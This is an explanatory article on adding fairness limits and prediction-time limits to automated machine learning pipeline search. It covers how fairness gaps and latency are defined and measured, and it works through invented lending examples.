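# Fairness and prediction-time limits as constraints in automated machine learning pipeline search

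## What is an automated pipeline search, and what does a constraint do to it?

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that builds predictive models with little manual tuning. A user supplies a table of past cases and specifies what to predict. The software then tries many ways of preparing the data and many kinds of model, and returns the combination that predicts best. Simões and Correia observe in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) that most AutoML frameworks still aim at predictive performance and little else. A bank or a hospital usually needs more, such as approval rates that differ little between demographic groups or an answer within a few milliseconds. Engineers can add these needs to the search as limits, but they have to build each candidate before they can tell whether it meets them.

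### From raw data to a score

A pipeline is the full chain of steps from raw data to prediction. A lender, for example, might start with records of past loans. Some incomes are missing, so an early step fills the gaps. Occupation is a word and most models need numbers, so another step turns it into columns of zeros and ones. Further steps may put age and income on a common scale, combine columns into new ones, or drop columns that carry little information. The model itself, perhaps a decision tree or a logistic regression, then gives each applicant a score. The early steps can affect fairness as much as the model does. *AutoML in Heavily Constrained Applications* (Neutatz, Lindauer and Abedjan, 2023) cites earlier work showing that filling gaps with a column's average introduces bias, so a search under a fairness limit should leave that option out.

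Most steps have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, give as examples the number of neurons in a neural network layer and the number of data points that a decision tree leaf must contain. As Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, the learning algorithm takes hyperparameters as input and outputs the model's parameters, such as the weights in a regression. Some hyperparameters matter only if another has a certain value. For example, the settings for a network's third layer have no effect if the network has only two layers.

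The number of possible pipelines grows quickly as steps are added. In their experiments with constraints, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2019, *An ADMM Based Framework for AutoML Pipeline Configuration*) searched over 8 options for scaling the data, 11 for transforming it, 7 for selecting columns and 11 models, which gives 6,776 combinations with 92 hyperparameters among them. At a minute each, training every combination once without tuning would take nearly five days, but the search was limited to one hour.

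To evaluate a candidate, the software sets aside part of the data as a validation set and trains the whole pipeline on the rest. It then uses the trained pipeline to predict outcomes for the validation set and compares those predictions with the actual outcomes. Liu and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and validated on 20%, using the same split for every candidate so that no pipeline got an easier set of cases than another. Cross-validation, a variant that takes more computation, repeats this process with a different part of the data set aside each time and averages the results.

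The search has to compare pipelines by a single number, called the objective. A common choice is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Liu and colleagues preferred AUROC to the error rate because it stays meaningful when one outcome is rare. Their loan data had about seven cases of the rarer outcome for every hundred of the more common one, so a model that always predicted the more common outcome would be right about 93% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

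The best validation score in a long search tends to overstate how well the winning pipeline will perform on new data. When there are hundreds of candidates, the winner's score reflects some luck on the validation cases as well as real quality. An unbiased estimate requires a test set, which is data that neither training nor the search has used.

### A score with no formula

The search tries candidates one by one because it usually treats the learning process as a black box, in which only the validation loss that each hyperparameter setting produces can be observed. Training a neural network is different because the error is an explicit function of the weights, and the slope of that function (its gradient) shows which way to adjust them. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) calls the idea of doing the same with hyperparameters "perfectly the right first reaction", but describes the black-box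 approach as the usual practice.

Liu and colleagues describe the loss as having no analytic form in the algorithm choices and hyperparameters, and hence no derivatives. This is partly because there is no halfway point between a random forest and a logistic regression at which to take a slope. Each score also requires a full training run, often with some randomness in it, so the same settings may score slightly differently the second time.

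"Black box" here describes the function from settings to score, not whether people can understand the model. A decision tree small enough to read on one page still has a black-box AUROC, because no one can work out its AUROC from the depth setting alone.

That leaves trial and error, and methods differ in how they choose what to try. Random search draws settings at random and keeps the best. Bayesian optimisation fits a quick-to-compute statistical model, the surrogate, to the results so far and uses it to pick the next candidate. The software trains that candidate, records the score, refits the surrogate and repeats until time runs out.

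Thornton and colleagues named the task the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, CASH for short, and were surprised to find no sign that anyone had considered it before. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Liu and colleagues use, it fits on one line:

$$\min_{z,\,\theta} \; f(z, \theta)$$

Here $z$ is the choice of exactly one algorithm for each step of the pipeline, $\theta$ is the set of hyperparameters, and $f$ is the validation loss, for instance 1 − AUROC. Thornton and colleagues observed that one can treat the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter, one that determines which of the others matter. Tools made for tuning a single model could therefore choose the algorithms too, provided they could handle hyperparameters that are sometimes irrelevant.

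### Adding limits

A constrained search keeps the same objective and adds conditions:

$$\min_{z,\,\theta} \; f(z, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(z, \theta) \le \varepsilon_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, M$$

Each $g_i$ is a measurable quantity of a pipeline, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the limit on it. A pipeline that meets all $M$ limits is feasible. Adding a limit changes which pipelines the search can select, but not the AUROC of any pipeline. Liu and colleagues' examples include a prediction time below 10 microseconds, a size in memory of at most 100 MB, and a fairness threshold that a regulator might impose. They also mention a cap on false positives in a loan default model, where a false positive means refusing credit to somebody eligible for it.

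This formula covers limits on the finished pipeline, such as prediction time, size or fairness. Neutatz and colleagues separate these from limits on the search, which are its running time, its memory and the number of parallel processes. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both may be measured in seconds or megabytes, but limiting a search to one hour does not limit the prediction time of the pipeline it returns, which can be a microsecond or a full second. The limits still interact, because training a candidate that turns out to be too slow uses up part of the hour.

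It also matters when a limit can be checked. If a neural network may have at most a million weights, the software can count them from the layer sizes before training. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) used this limit in an experiment on recognising handwritten digits. Neutatz and colleagues note that such a limit needs only an if statement at the start of the evaluation, which rejects a candidate that breaks the limit before it is trained. Checking a limit on a fairness gap, and usually one on prediction time, requires training the pipeline and measuring it, which makes the limit a black-box constraint.

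Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, sort constraints more finely. They write for fields such as engineering design, where an expensive computer simulation plays the part that training plays here. Besides asking whether one can check a constraint without a run, they ask whether one can measure the size of a violation or only get a yes or no, and whether a run that breaks the constraint still produces meaningful output. They also ask whether the problem states the constraint at all, since some constraints come to light only when a run crashes. (Their word for a stated constraint is "known", which is unlucky, because Neutatz and colleagues use "known" for a limit that one can check before training.)

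By these criteria, limits on a fairness gap and prediction time are fairly easy to handle. Checking them takes a run, but the user states them explicitly, both are measured as numbers, and a pipeline that violates them still has a valid AUROC. If the limit on the gap is 0.05 and a candidate has a gap of 0.06, the software can record a miss of 0.01, which is far more useful than recording only a failure, because near misses suggest where to look next. A timing test that stops at the limit to save time loses this information, since it can't show how far over the limit the pipeline was. By contrast, when a training run diverges, the weights run off to extreme values and no usable model comes out. The objective then has no value, and the 2014 experiment with the million weights had to treat divergence as a yes or no.

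### A lending example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lender wants a model that scores loan applicants, and sets two limits: the approval rates of two age groups may differ by at most 0.05, and a prediction may take at most 10 milliseconds. The engineers first run a free search, for AUROC alone. Its history includes these four pipelines, with all figures from the validation set:

| Pipeline | AUROC | Difference in approval rates | Time per prediction | Feasible |
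|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.11 | 45 ms | no |
| B | 0.77 | 0.09 | 18 ms | no |
| C | 0.76 | 0.06 | 6 ms | no |
| D | 0.74 | 0.04 | 1 ms | yes |

The search returns A. With A, the lender might approve 61% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones, more than twice the permitted difference. A also takes more than four times the permitted prediction time. So after the search, the engineers go back through its history and discard every pipeline that breaks a limit. B breaks both. C is fast enough, but its difference in approval rates is 0.01 over the limit. Only D remains, and its AUROC is 0.04 lower than A's.

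D may well be a poor representative of the feasible pipelines, since the search was never directed at improving it. Once A and B had scored 0.78 and 0.77, a search guided by AUROC would probably use most of its remaining runs on variations of those two and few on variations of C and D. If the search had included the limits from the start, C would have counted as a near miss and D as the best feasible pipeline so far. Most runs would then have gone to pipelines similar to C and D, such as the same model with fewer trees or a different selection of columns. Such a search might find a pipeline E with an AUROC of 0.755, a difference of 0.048 and a time of 7 ms. E is feasible, and its AUROC is 0.015 higher than D's.

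The constrained search may also miss E, because its budget could run out with D still in the lead. A free search could find E by chance, and checking its results afterwards would then recover it. If the limits were 0.12 and 50 ms, A would pass and the lender would not need a constrained search. As the limits tighten, feasible pipelines tend to lie further from the region that a search for accuracy alone explores, so a free search's history is likely to contain fewer of them.

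### Who brought such limits into pipeline search

Researchers tuned models under black-box limits before there were AutoML systems that accepted such limits. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) tuned a neural network with three hidden layers, with prediction time limited to 2 ms on a particular graphics card, averaged over 1,000 predictions, each for a batch of 128 images. But it tuned only that one kind of model, and did not choose among algorithms or configure data preparation.

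Liu and colleagues at IBM Research extended the idea to whole pipelines in a paper that first appeared in 2019 and then at the AAAI conference in 2020. They call their system "the first AutoML framework that explicitly handles general black-box constraints". Anyone could already handle constraints indirectly, by filtering the results of an ordinary search or subtracting a penalty from the score of a pipeline that broke a limit. The framework uses ADMM, which splits one optimisation problem into smaller ones and solves them in turn. In their tests on loan data, it found better feasible pipelines than an unconstrained search with filtering did.

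Other systems were slow to add support for constraints. Ram, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Constrained CASH Problems with ADMM*, noted that the available solvers did not directly handle constraints such as fairness. Three years later, Neutatz and colleagues found that leading systems, including Auto-Sklearn, AutoGluon and TPOT, still had no built-in support for limits on the finished pipeline. Their own system, CAML, lets the user set thresholds for training time, prediction time, pipeline size and one measure of fairness.

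## How is a fairness gap turned into a number the search can limit?

The lender in the example above limited the difference in approval rates between two age groups. This is one of several common fairness gaps, and a pipeline can have a wide gap by one definition and none by another. The software measures them all in much the same way, by computing a rate for each group in the validation set and comparing the rates. The result is the number $g$, which must not exceed the limit $\varepsilon$.

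The software has to know which group each person in the validation set belongs to, but the pipeline doesn't have to take the group as an input. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an advantage of enforcing fairness through the search, because some other methods need the group at prediction time, when it may be unavailable.

Approval rates also depend on a cut-off, the score above which the lender approves. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the cut-off can change the fairness gap while the AUROC stays the same. Engineers therefore have to fix the cut-off, or a rule for choosing it, before a limit on that gap has a definite meaning.

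### Gaps between two groups

Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the pipeline approves an applicant, $Y = 1$ that the applicant would repay, and $S$ the applicant's group, $a$ or $b$. The statistical parity difference compares approval rates:

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=b)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

When this difference is zero, the pipeline satisfies statistical parity, also known as demographic parity. (The survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) lists several more names, including "equal acceptance rates".)

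The equal opportunity difference looks only at people who would repay, and compares the share of them that the pipeline approves, known as the true positive rate:

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=b)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Equalised odds keeps this condition and adds the same one for people who would default ($Y=0$ instead of $Y=1$). The share of them that the pipeline approves is the false positive rate. The search can therefore limit each of the two differences separately, or set one limit on the larger of them.

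Pipeline A in the lending example approved 61% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the older applicants and 60% of the younger ones would repay. A's results might then look like this:

| | Older | Younger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 61% | 50% | 0.11 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 72% | 72% | 0 |
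| Approved, among those who would default | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Would repay, among those approved | 94% | 86% | 0.08 |

A breaks a limit of 0.05 on statistical parity by a wide margin, yet it satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly. Its approval rates differ only because the two groups have different base rates (the share of people who would repay). Even a perfect model, which approved exactly the people who would repay, would have a statistical parity difference of 0.20. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) note in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that statistical parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ.

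The choice between these definitions depends partly on how much one trusts the recorded outcomes. If younger borrowers defaulted more often because past lenders gave them worse terms, those defaults still count as correct labels under equalised odds. Weerts and colleagues describe equalised odds as a metric that preserves the status quo and demographic parity as one that changes it. Demographic parity can also be computed without outcomes, whereas equal opportunity and equalised odds require knowing who would have repaid, which a lender learns only about the people it lent to.

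### The 80% rule

The 80% rule compares approval rates by division. The lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher one. Written as a limit in the same form as the others, with $r_a$ and $r_b$ for the two approval rates, it is

$$1 - \frac{\min(r_a, r_b)}{\max(r_a, r_b)} \le 0.2$$

*Algorithmic Fairness* lists this ratio measure as disparate impact. The rule comes from US hiring guidelines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is moving to withdraw those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

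A ratio and a difference can give opposite verdicts on the same pipeline:

| Approval rates | Ratio | At least 0.8? | Difference | At most 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 51% | 0.85 | yes | 0.09 | no |
| 4% and 2% | 0.50 | no | 0.02 | yes |

The two tests agree when the higher rate is 25%, because a fifth of 25% is 5 percentage points. The difference limit is stricter than the ratio test above that rate and looser below it. A difference limit of 0.05 would therefore give applicants very different protection at a lender that approves most of them than at an employer that hires one in thirty.

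The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. Approval rates of 4% and 2% have a ratio of 0.5, but the corresponding refusal rates of 96% and 98% have a ratio of 0.98. The difference is 0.02 in both cases. Credit datasets often code default as the positive class, so a ratio test on "positive predictions" may be comparing refusals, and the second row of the table would then pass easily.

### More than two groups

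With several groups, the usual gap is the largest rate minus the smallest:

$$g = \max_j r_j - \min_j r_j$$

If this is within the limit, so is the difference between any two groups. With five age groups, one number covers all ten pairs.

The size of the gap depends on the choice of groups as well as the formula. Suppose a pipeline approves 70% of younger men and older women but 30% of older men and younger women, and the four groups are equally large. It approves 50% of men, women, younger people and older people, so it meets separate limits on sex and age with a gap of zero for each. The gap across the four combined groups is 0.40. Splitting groups further can never reduce the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates, because each group's rate is an average of the rates in its parts.

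Simões and Correia measured gaps this way, over every combination of the sensitive attributes in each dataset. One dataset, Adult, contains US census records and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Over combinations of age, race and sex, its equalised-odds gap averaged 0.99 when they searched for predictive performance alone, and 0.97 when the objective included fairness. Some of those combinations contain very few people (the smallest race category is 0.8% of the data before any split by age and sex), so sampling error probably accounts for much of the gap. With a limit of 0.05 on this measure, a search on Adult would have had little or nothing to return.

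### What Liu and colleagues limited

Liu and colleagues use the name "disparate impact" for the fairness limit in their loan experiment. They cite a 2010 paper by Calders and Verwer, the same one that Weerts and colleagues cite for demographic parity, so a reader would reasonably expect a limit on approval rates. The formula in their appendix is different:

$$g = \max_j \text{AUROC}_j - \min_j \text{AUROC}_j$$

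Here $j$ runs over five age groups, from applicants in their twenties to those in their sixties. A limit of 0.05 requires the pipeline to rank applicants about equally well within every age group, but it does not constrain approval rates.

Subtracting the same amount from a pipeline's score for every applicant in their twenties doesn't change the order within that group, so the group's AUROC and $g$ stay the same. But with one cut-off for everybody, fewer applicants in their twenties get a loan, and if the amount is large enough, none do. Limiting unequal accuracy is reasonable, because a group that the model ranks almost at random gets arbitrary decisions, but unequal accuracy isn't what most people mean by disparate impact.

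Liu and colleagues set the fairness limit between 0.05 and 0.15 when they studied fairness limits, but held it at 0.7 when they studied limits on prediction time. The 0.7 limit can have excluded very few pipelines, because an AUROC gap that large would need an AUROC above 0.7 for one age group and below 0.3, far worse than random scoring, for another.

Simões and Correia include a related measure called ABROCA. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, and ABROCA is the area between the curves of two groups. ABROCA picks up differences that an AUROC gap misses, because curves that cross can have equal AUROCs and still have a sizeable area between them.

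### Why some definitions conflict

In the table for pipeline A, applicants who would repay had the same chance of approval in both groups, but approved older applicants were more likely to repay than approved younger ones. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts a dispute of this kind from 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) then proved that a score cannot be fair in both senses unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

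The conflict between statistical parity and equalised odds takes one line of algebra. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The approval rate is then $p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one approval rate from the other gives

$$r_a - r_b = (p_a - p_b)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

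For pipeline A this is 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11, the figure in the table. With unequal base rates, the right-hand side is zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means the pipeline approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the general version for scores. They also show that statistical parity conflicts with the property Northpointe claimed. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repaying in both groups, and likewise for every other score, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with unequal base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores.

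Weaker definitions can be satisfied together. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that statistical parity is compatible with predictive parity, which requires only that approved applicants repay equally often in each group. In the lending example, the lender could approve half of each group and have 90% of those approved repay in each. But it would then approve 56% of the older applicants who would repay and 75% of the younger applicants who would, an equal opportunity difference of 0.19.

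A search under limits rarely requires a gap of exactly zero, and allowing small gaps makes the conflict between fairness measures much milder. Suppose the lender limits the statistical parity difference to 0.05. If TPR and FPR had to be exactly equal across groups, TPR could exceed FPR by at most 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, less than half of what A achieves. If they too may differ by 0.05, the maximum doubles to 0.50. One pipeline that reaches it approves 72% of the younger applicants who would repay and 67% of the older ones. Among applicants who would default, it approves 22% of the younger and 17% of the older. This puts older applicants who would repay at some disadvantage.

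Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that slightly relaxing seemingly incompatible limits allows a large set of models to meet them at once. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusted the outputs of trained models to reduce violations of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, and report little loss of performance. The slack needed depends on the base rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs* includes an approximate version of its theorem, which states that nearly meeting all its conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

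### Several limits at once

Each fairness definition adds a condition $g_i \le \varepsilon_i$ to the constrained search. Perrone and colleagues tuned random forests on Adult with a limit of 0.05 on the difference in false positive rates, then added the same limit on equal opportunity, then on statistical parity. The selected models became fairer with each added limit and lost relatively little accuracy.

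The search still needs a way to compare candidates that break different limits. Neutatz and colleagues add up how far a pipeline misses each limit, and count its predictive performance only once the total is zero. A pipeline that misses one limit by 0.02 and another by 0.01 therefore ranks the same as one that misses a single limit by 0.03. Simões and Correia set no limits and instead average three fairness measures into the objective. An improvement in one measure can then offset a decline in another, whereas separate limits would cap each measure. Compared with their search for performance alone, the average gap in positive predictions fell by 4% on Adult and 29% on a bank-marketing dataset, while ABROCA rose by 8% and 5%.

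However, no list of limits covers every kind of unfairness. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the two groups' data differ at all, a pipeline that satisfies any finite list of fairness criteria will still violate another, even with equal base rates. Calling a pipeline "feasible" therefore means only that it meets the specified limits.

### Useless models that pass

A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap, because its approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are the same in every group. These rates are all 1 if it approves everybody and all 0 if it refuses everybody. In the second case, the 80% rule divides zero by zero, so the software needs a convention for handling it. A constant score also has an AUROC of 0.5 in every group, so it passes the limit that Liu and colleagues used.

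A search can drift towards models that make the same prediction for every input, even if nobody put them in the search space. Many models have a regularisation setting, which keeps their weights close to zero to prevent overfitting. Perrone and colleagues note that as this setting grows without bound, the prediction becomes the same for every input, and the model satisfies all the fairness definitions they consider. In one of their runs on Adult, with a limit of 0.05 on statistical parity, random search found no fair model more accurate than one that always predicts the majority class. That model has an accuracy of about 0.763, because roughly 76% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less. Someone who saw only its accuracy and fairness gap might think it was a decent result.

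A model that always predicts one class meets any equal-opportunity limit, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and negatives it gets right, is only 0.50. Neutatz and colleagues compared systems under several such limits. Under the strictest, which allowed no difference between groups, their extended version of Auto-Sklearn2 had the highest average balanced accuracy, exactly 0.50, while their own system, CAML, averaged 0.10. Auto-Sklearn2 falls back on constant models, called dummy classifiers, when it finds no other model. Neutatz and colleagues left these out of CAML because users expect a system to fit actual models. CAML's average is far below chance, so it must count runs without a feasible pipeline as zero. Auto-Sklearn2 had therefore returned useless models where CAML mostly returned none. Under a slightly looser limit, CAML led by 0.61 to 0.56.

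Simões and Correia guard against the problem in the objective. Half of their performance score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely predictions match outcomes and by convention is 0 for a constant answer. The other half is the true positive rate, which they added so that a pipeline that labels everyone negative, and so appears fair, would score badly. But a pipeline that labels everyone positive has a true positive rate of 1 and no fairness gap. It would score 0.20 on their formula, where lower is better, compared with about 0.35 for the fairness-aware pipelines they found on Adult. Those pipelines had an average true positive rate of 0.61, so the search did not settle on labelling everyone positive. AUROC and balanced accuracy are 0.5 for both kinds of constant answer, so with either as the objective, a constant model can be selected only if the search has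 found no feasible pipeline that does better than chance.

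## How is prediction time measured so that a limit on it means something?

The lender's second limit, 10 milliseconds per prediction, has a definite meaning only if the engineers specify how to time the pipeline. The same pipeline can take 10 microseconds or 3 milliseconds per applicant, depending on how they time it. They have to specify how many rows go in at once, which steps the timing covers, which machine runs them, and whether the limit applies to the average call or to the slowest ones.

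### One row or a thousand

Suppose a pipeline scores 1,000 applicants in 10 ms, or 10 µs each. Given a single applicant, it may still take 3 ms. The tutorial for the AutoML system AutoGluon explains that various operations have a fixed cost regardless of the amount of data. If the total time rises in a straight line with the number of rows $n$, these two measurements give

$$t(n) \approx 2.99 \text{ ms} + 0.007 \text{ ms} \times n$$

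The fixed cost makes up almost all of the time for a single-row call, but only 3 µs of the 10 µs per row in the batch. The 10 µs figure measures throughput, and every applicant in the batch still waits the full 10 ms for an answer. Throughput is the right measure for a lender that rescores all its customers overnight, but if an applicant is waiting at a website, the lender needs the time for a single-row call.

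Liu and colleagues set limits of 1 to 20 µs in their loan experiment, but do not state how they measured prediction time, including how many rows they passed per call or whether the figure is an average or a percentile. They ran everything single-threaded on virtual machines with 8 cores and 8 GB of memory. They probably divided the time for a whole batch by the number of rows, since a single call to a pipeline with several steps rarely finishes in 10 µs. Their validation set had about 2,000 rows, so a pipeline at 10 µs per row would have scored it in about 20 ms.

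Neutatz and colleagues set limits of 0.79 to 3.02 ms and also did not describe how they measured prediction time. Their tightest limit is about 40 times Liu and colleagues' loosest, although both groups searched mainly over scikit-learn models. The two groups almost certainly timed different things, so their limits are not comparable. In the 2015 neural-network experiment, the timing was specified, and the limit of 2 ms per batch of 128 images is equivalent to about 16 µs per image.

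### Average calls and slow calls

A pipeline may take 4 ms for each of 980 calls out of 1,000 and 200 ms for each of the other 20, perhaps because another program was using the processor. Its average is 7.9 ms, which meets the lender's limit, yet one applicant in fifty waits 200 ms. The pipeline would fail if the limit applied instead to the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of calls finish.

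Checking a limit on the 99th percentile takes many timings, because only ten of every 1,000 calls fall above that percentile. If 1.5% of a pipeline's calls exceed a 10 ms limit in the long run, the pipeline should fail. In 1,000 independent timings, however, it would have ten or fewer slow calls, and so pass, about 12% of the time. With only 100 timings, a pipeline with 3% slow calls would pass about one time in five. Real timings are less informative than independent ones, since slow calls tend to come in clusters.

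At 10 ms a call, 100,000 timings would estimate the share of slow calls to within about 0.06 percentage points, but they would take 17 minutes. A search that has an hour for hundreds of candidates can't spend that long on each one. It can time every candidate briefly and run the long test only on a few finalists. Some finalists will have passed the brief test by luck, so it helps to set the limit during the search slightly below the real one.

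### Which steps, on which machine

Pipeline E in the lending example took 7 ms. If that covered only the model, and data preparation takes another 2 ms, the pipeline takes 9 ms. The lender may also have to fetch the applicant's payment history from a database. If this takes 5 ms, the applicant waits 14 ms, and a 10 ms limit on the whole request leaves the pipeline only 5 ms. The search can't speed up the database, but it can avoid the lookup by selecting only columns that don't use the payment history. A test that times only the pipeline doesn't measure the time this saves.

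Prediction time also depends on whether the model is already in memory. By default, AutoGluon loads models from disk one at a time as a prediction needs them. According to its tutorial, keeping them in memory can make single predictions up to ten times faster. The number of threads matters too. A random forest can answer one request sooner by spreading its trees over eight cores, but this helps little if eight requests arrive together.

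The same tutorial gives an example of two Amazon cloud machines that cost about the same, though one is about 1.6 times faster. A pipeline that takes 7 ms on the faster machine would take about 11 ms on the slower one, so it would be feasible only on the faster one.

To state its limit completely, the lender might therefore require the pipeline to turn one applicant's raw record into a score in at most 10 ms at the 99th percentile. The lender would measure this with the pipeline already in memory, on one thread of the machine type that will serve applicants.

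Neutatz and colleagues adjust for hardware, but only for the search budget. Their system, CAML, has learned from past runs which parts of the search space to explore in a given time, but 30 seconds on a fast machine may achieve as much as several minutes on a slow one. They therefore ran the same search on the machine used for the past runs and on a new one, and recorded how validation accuracy improved over time. If the new machine reaches in 30 seconds the accuracy that the old one reached in, say, 60, CAML picks the search space it would use for 60 seconds but still searches for only 30. The adjustment raised average balanced accuracy by about 0.04 for 10-second searches and 0.01 for 30-second ones, and made no visible difference at one or five minutes.

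The mapping compares how quickly two machines find good pipelines, so it does not calibrate prediction time. Whether a pipeline meets a 1 ms limit depends on how quickly the finished pipeline makes a prediction on the machine that runs it. A single conversion factor between machines wouldn't be reliable, because the speed of some models depends mostly on the processor and that of others on how fast data moves from memory. The safest approach is to time candidate pipelines on the kind of machine that will serve the predictions.

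### AutoGluon's limit

AutoGluon 0.3.2, the version Neutatz and colleagues tested, had no built-in limit on prediction time, but the current version, 1.6, has one. According to the documentation, the `infer_limit` setting of *TabularPredictor.fit*, the function that trains the models, is the maximum prediction time per row in seconds. A second setting gives the batch size used to estimate that time, which is 10,000 rows by default. AutoGluon avoids training models that would exceed the limit, and stops with an error if it cannot meet it.

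The meaning of a per-row time limit depends on the batch size. In the documentation's example, a limit of 50 ms per row with batches of 1,000 rows allows 50 seconds per batch. A website would need a batch size of 1, which the documentation advises against where possible because each row takes much longer. The tutorial describes limits below 20 ms as difficult to meet with single rows, and the lender's limit is 10 ms. With batches of 10,000 rows, the tutorial uses a limit of 0.05 ms per row.

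The estimate also assumes that the user has loaded all models into memory and, if AutoGluon uses bagging, has replaced the copies of each model with a single model retrained on all the data. Bagging trains about ten copies of each model on different parts of the data and averages their predictions. AutoGluon's estimate is that replacing the copies makes prediction about eight times faster, so a user who keeps them may exceed the limit by a wide margin. The tutorial's example ends by timing the final model on a batch of test data, which is a sensible check for any system. The limit is an average per row, so it does not prevent occasional slow calls.

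### What makes a pipeline slow

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, so it has to run all of them. Searching for accuracy alone tends to produce ensembles. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found in *TabArena* that each type of model generally performs best as an ensemble of several tuned versions. In AutoGluon, bagging and stacking (feeding some models' predictions into others) can multiply prediction time by up to 20.

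CAML builds its ensembles greedily, repeatedly adding the pipeline that most improves validation performance, as long as the ensemble meets every limit. The prediction-time limit must apply to the whole ensemble, because two members that take 6 ms each need 12 ms if they run in turn. *Hardware Aware Ensemble Selection for Balancing Predictive Accuracy and Cost* (2024) instead uses models that a search has already trained to build a range of ensembles, from small and fast to large and accurate. Its successor, *HAPEns* (2026), balances accuracy against prediction time, memory and disk use, and covered the trade-off significantly better than the methods it was compared with. The user can then pick the most accurate ensemble that is fast enough, without training the individual models further.

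Another remedy is distillation, which trains one small model to imitate the predictions of the whole ensemble. AutoGluon supports this but recommends trying other options first, since distillation may greatly reduce accuracy.

Some single models are slow because they keep the training data and use it for every prediction. A nearest-neighbour model searches the stored rows for those most similar to the new one, which takes longer as the training data grows. Some kernel methods also compare each new row with stored training rows, to replace its columns with new ones based on similarity. Liu and colleagues' search space includes both kinds of method, so a pipeline can be slow because of its data preparation even if its final model is a fast logistic regression.

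CAML learned some of these differences from experience. Under a limit on prediction time, it included nearest neighbours in the search space 13 percentage points less often than without one, and random forests 40 points more often. Neutatz and colleagues say it included random forests more often because passing a row down each tree takes little computation. That can't be the whole explanation, because extremely randomised trees predict in the same way and CAML included them 9 points less often.

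Tabular foundation models are a newer source of delay. These neural networks are pretrained on many tables and take the user's training rows as input alongside the row to predict. They need little or no training on the user's data, but most of the computation happens at prediction time. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from the company Prior Labs, its models' running time grows with the square of the number of training rows above 128,000. The models can process the training rows once and store the results, after which predictions take well under a second. That is fast enough for many uses but could still be many times the lender's 10 ms.

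### Ruling out slow candidates early

A search can save time by rejecting a slow candidate before it has finished training. CAML first trains each candidate on ten rows per class, then keeps doubling the sample. It stops as soon as the candidate exceeds a limit on a quantity that can only grow with more data, such as training time or pipeline size. The same rule would work for the prediction time of nearest neighbours, which grows with the number of training rows. For logistic regression, prediction time hardly depends on that number, so the time measured on the smallest sample is already close to the final one.

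Engineers can sometimes estimate prediction time from the settings alone. Suppose a forest with 100 trees takes 4 ms and one with 200 trees of the same depth takes 7 ms. That suggests 1 ms of fixed time plus 3 ms per hundred trees, so a forest of this kind can have up to 300 trees and stay within the lender's limit. The search can then skip larger forests without training them. The estimate holds only for that machine and roughly that depth, so the engineers still need to time the final pipeline.

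Researchers in neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks, faced this problem earlier. Many had used the number of arithmetic operations as a stand-in for speed. In 2018, Google's MnasNet reported that two image networks with nearly the same number of operations took 113 ms and 183 ms on a phone, and its search timed candidates on real phones instead. Later that year, Facebook's FBNet timed each building block once and estimated a network's total time by adding up the times of its blocks. In 2024, Nvidia's Puzzle applied similar ideas to language models, searching for faster replacements for parts of a trained model under limits on speed and memory on the target hardware.

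### Accuracy against prediction time in recent benchmarks

TabArena, a benchmark that Erickson and colleagues launched in 2025, records prediction time as well as accuracy for models on 51 datasets. Contributors may use any hardware, provided they log it. In the initial runs, foundation models and some neural networks had a graphics card, while tree-based models ran on eight processor cores, so differences in prediction time partly reflect the hardware.

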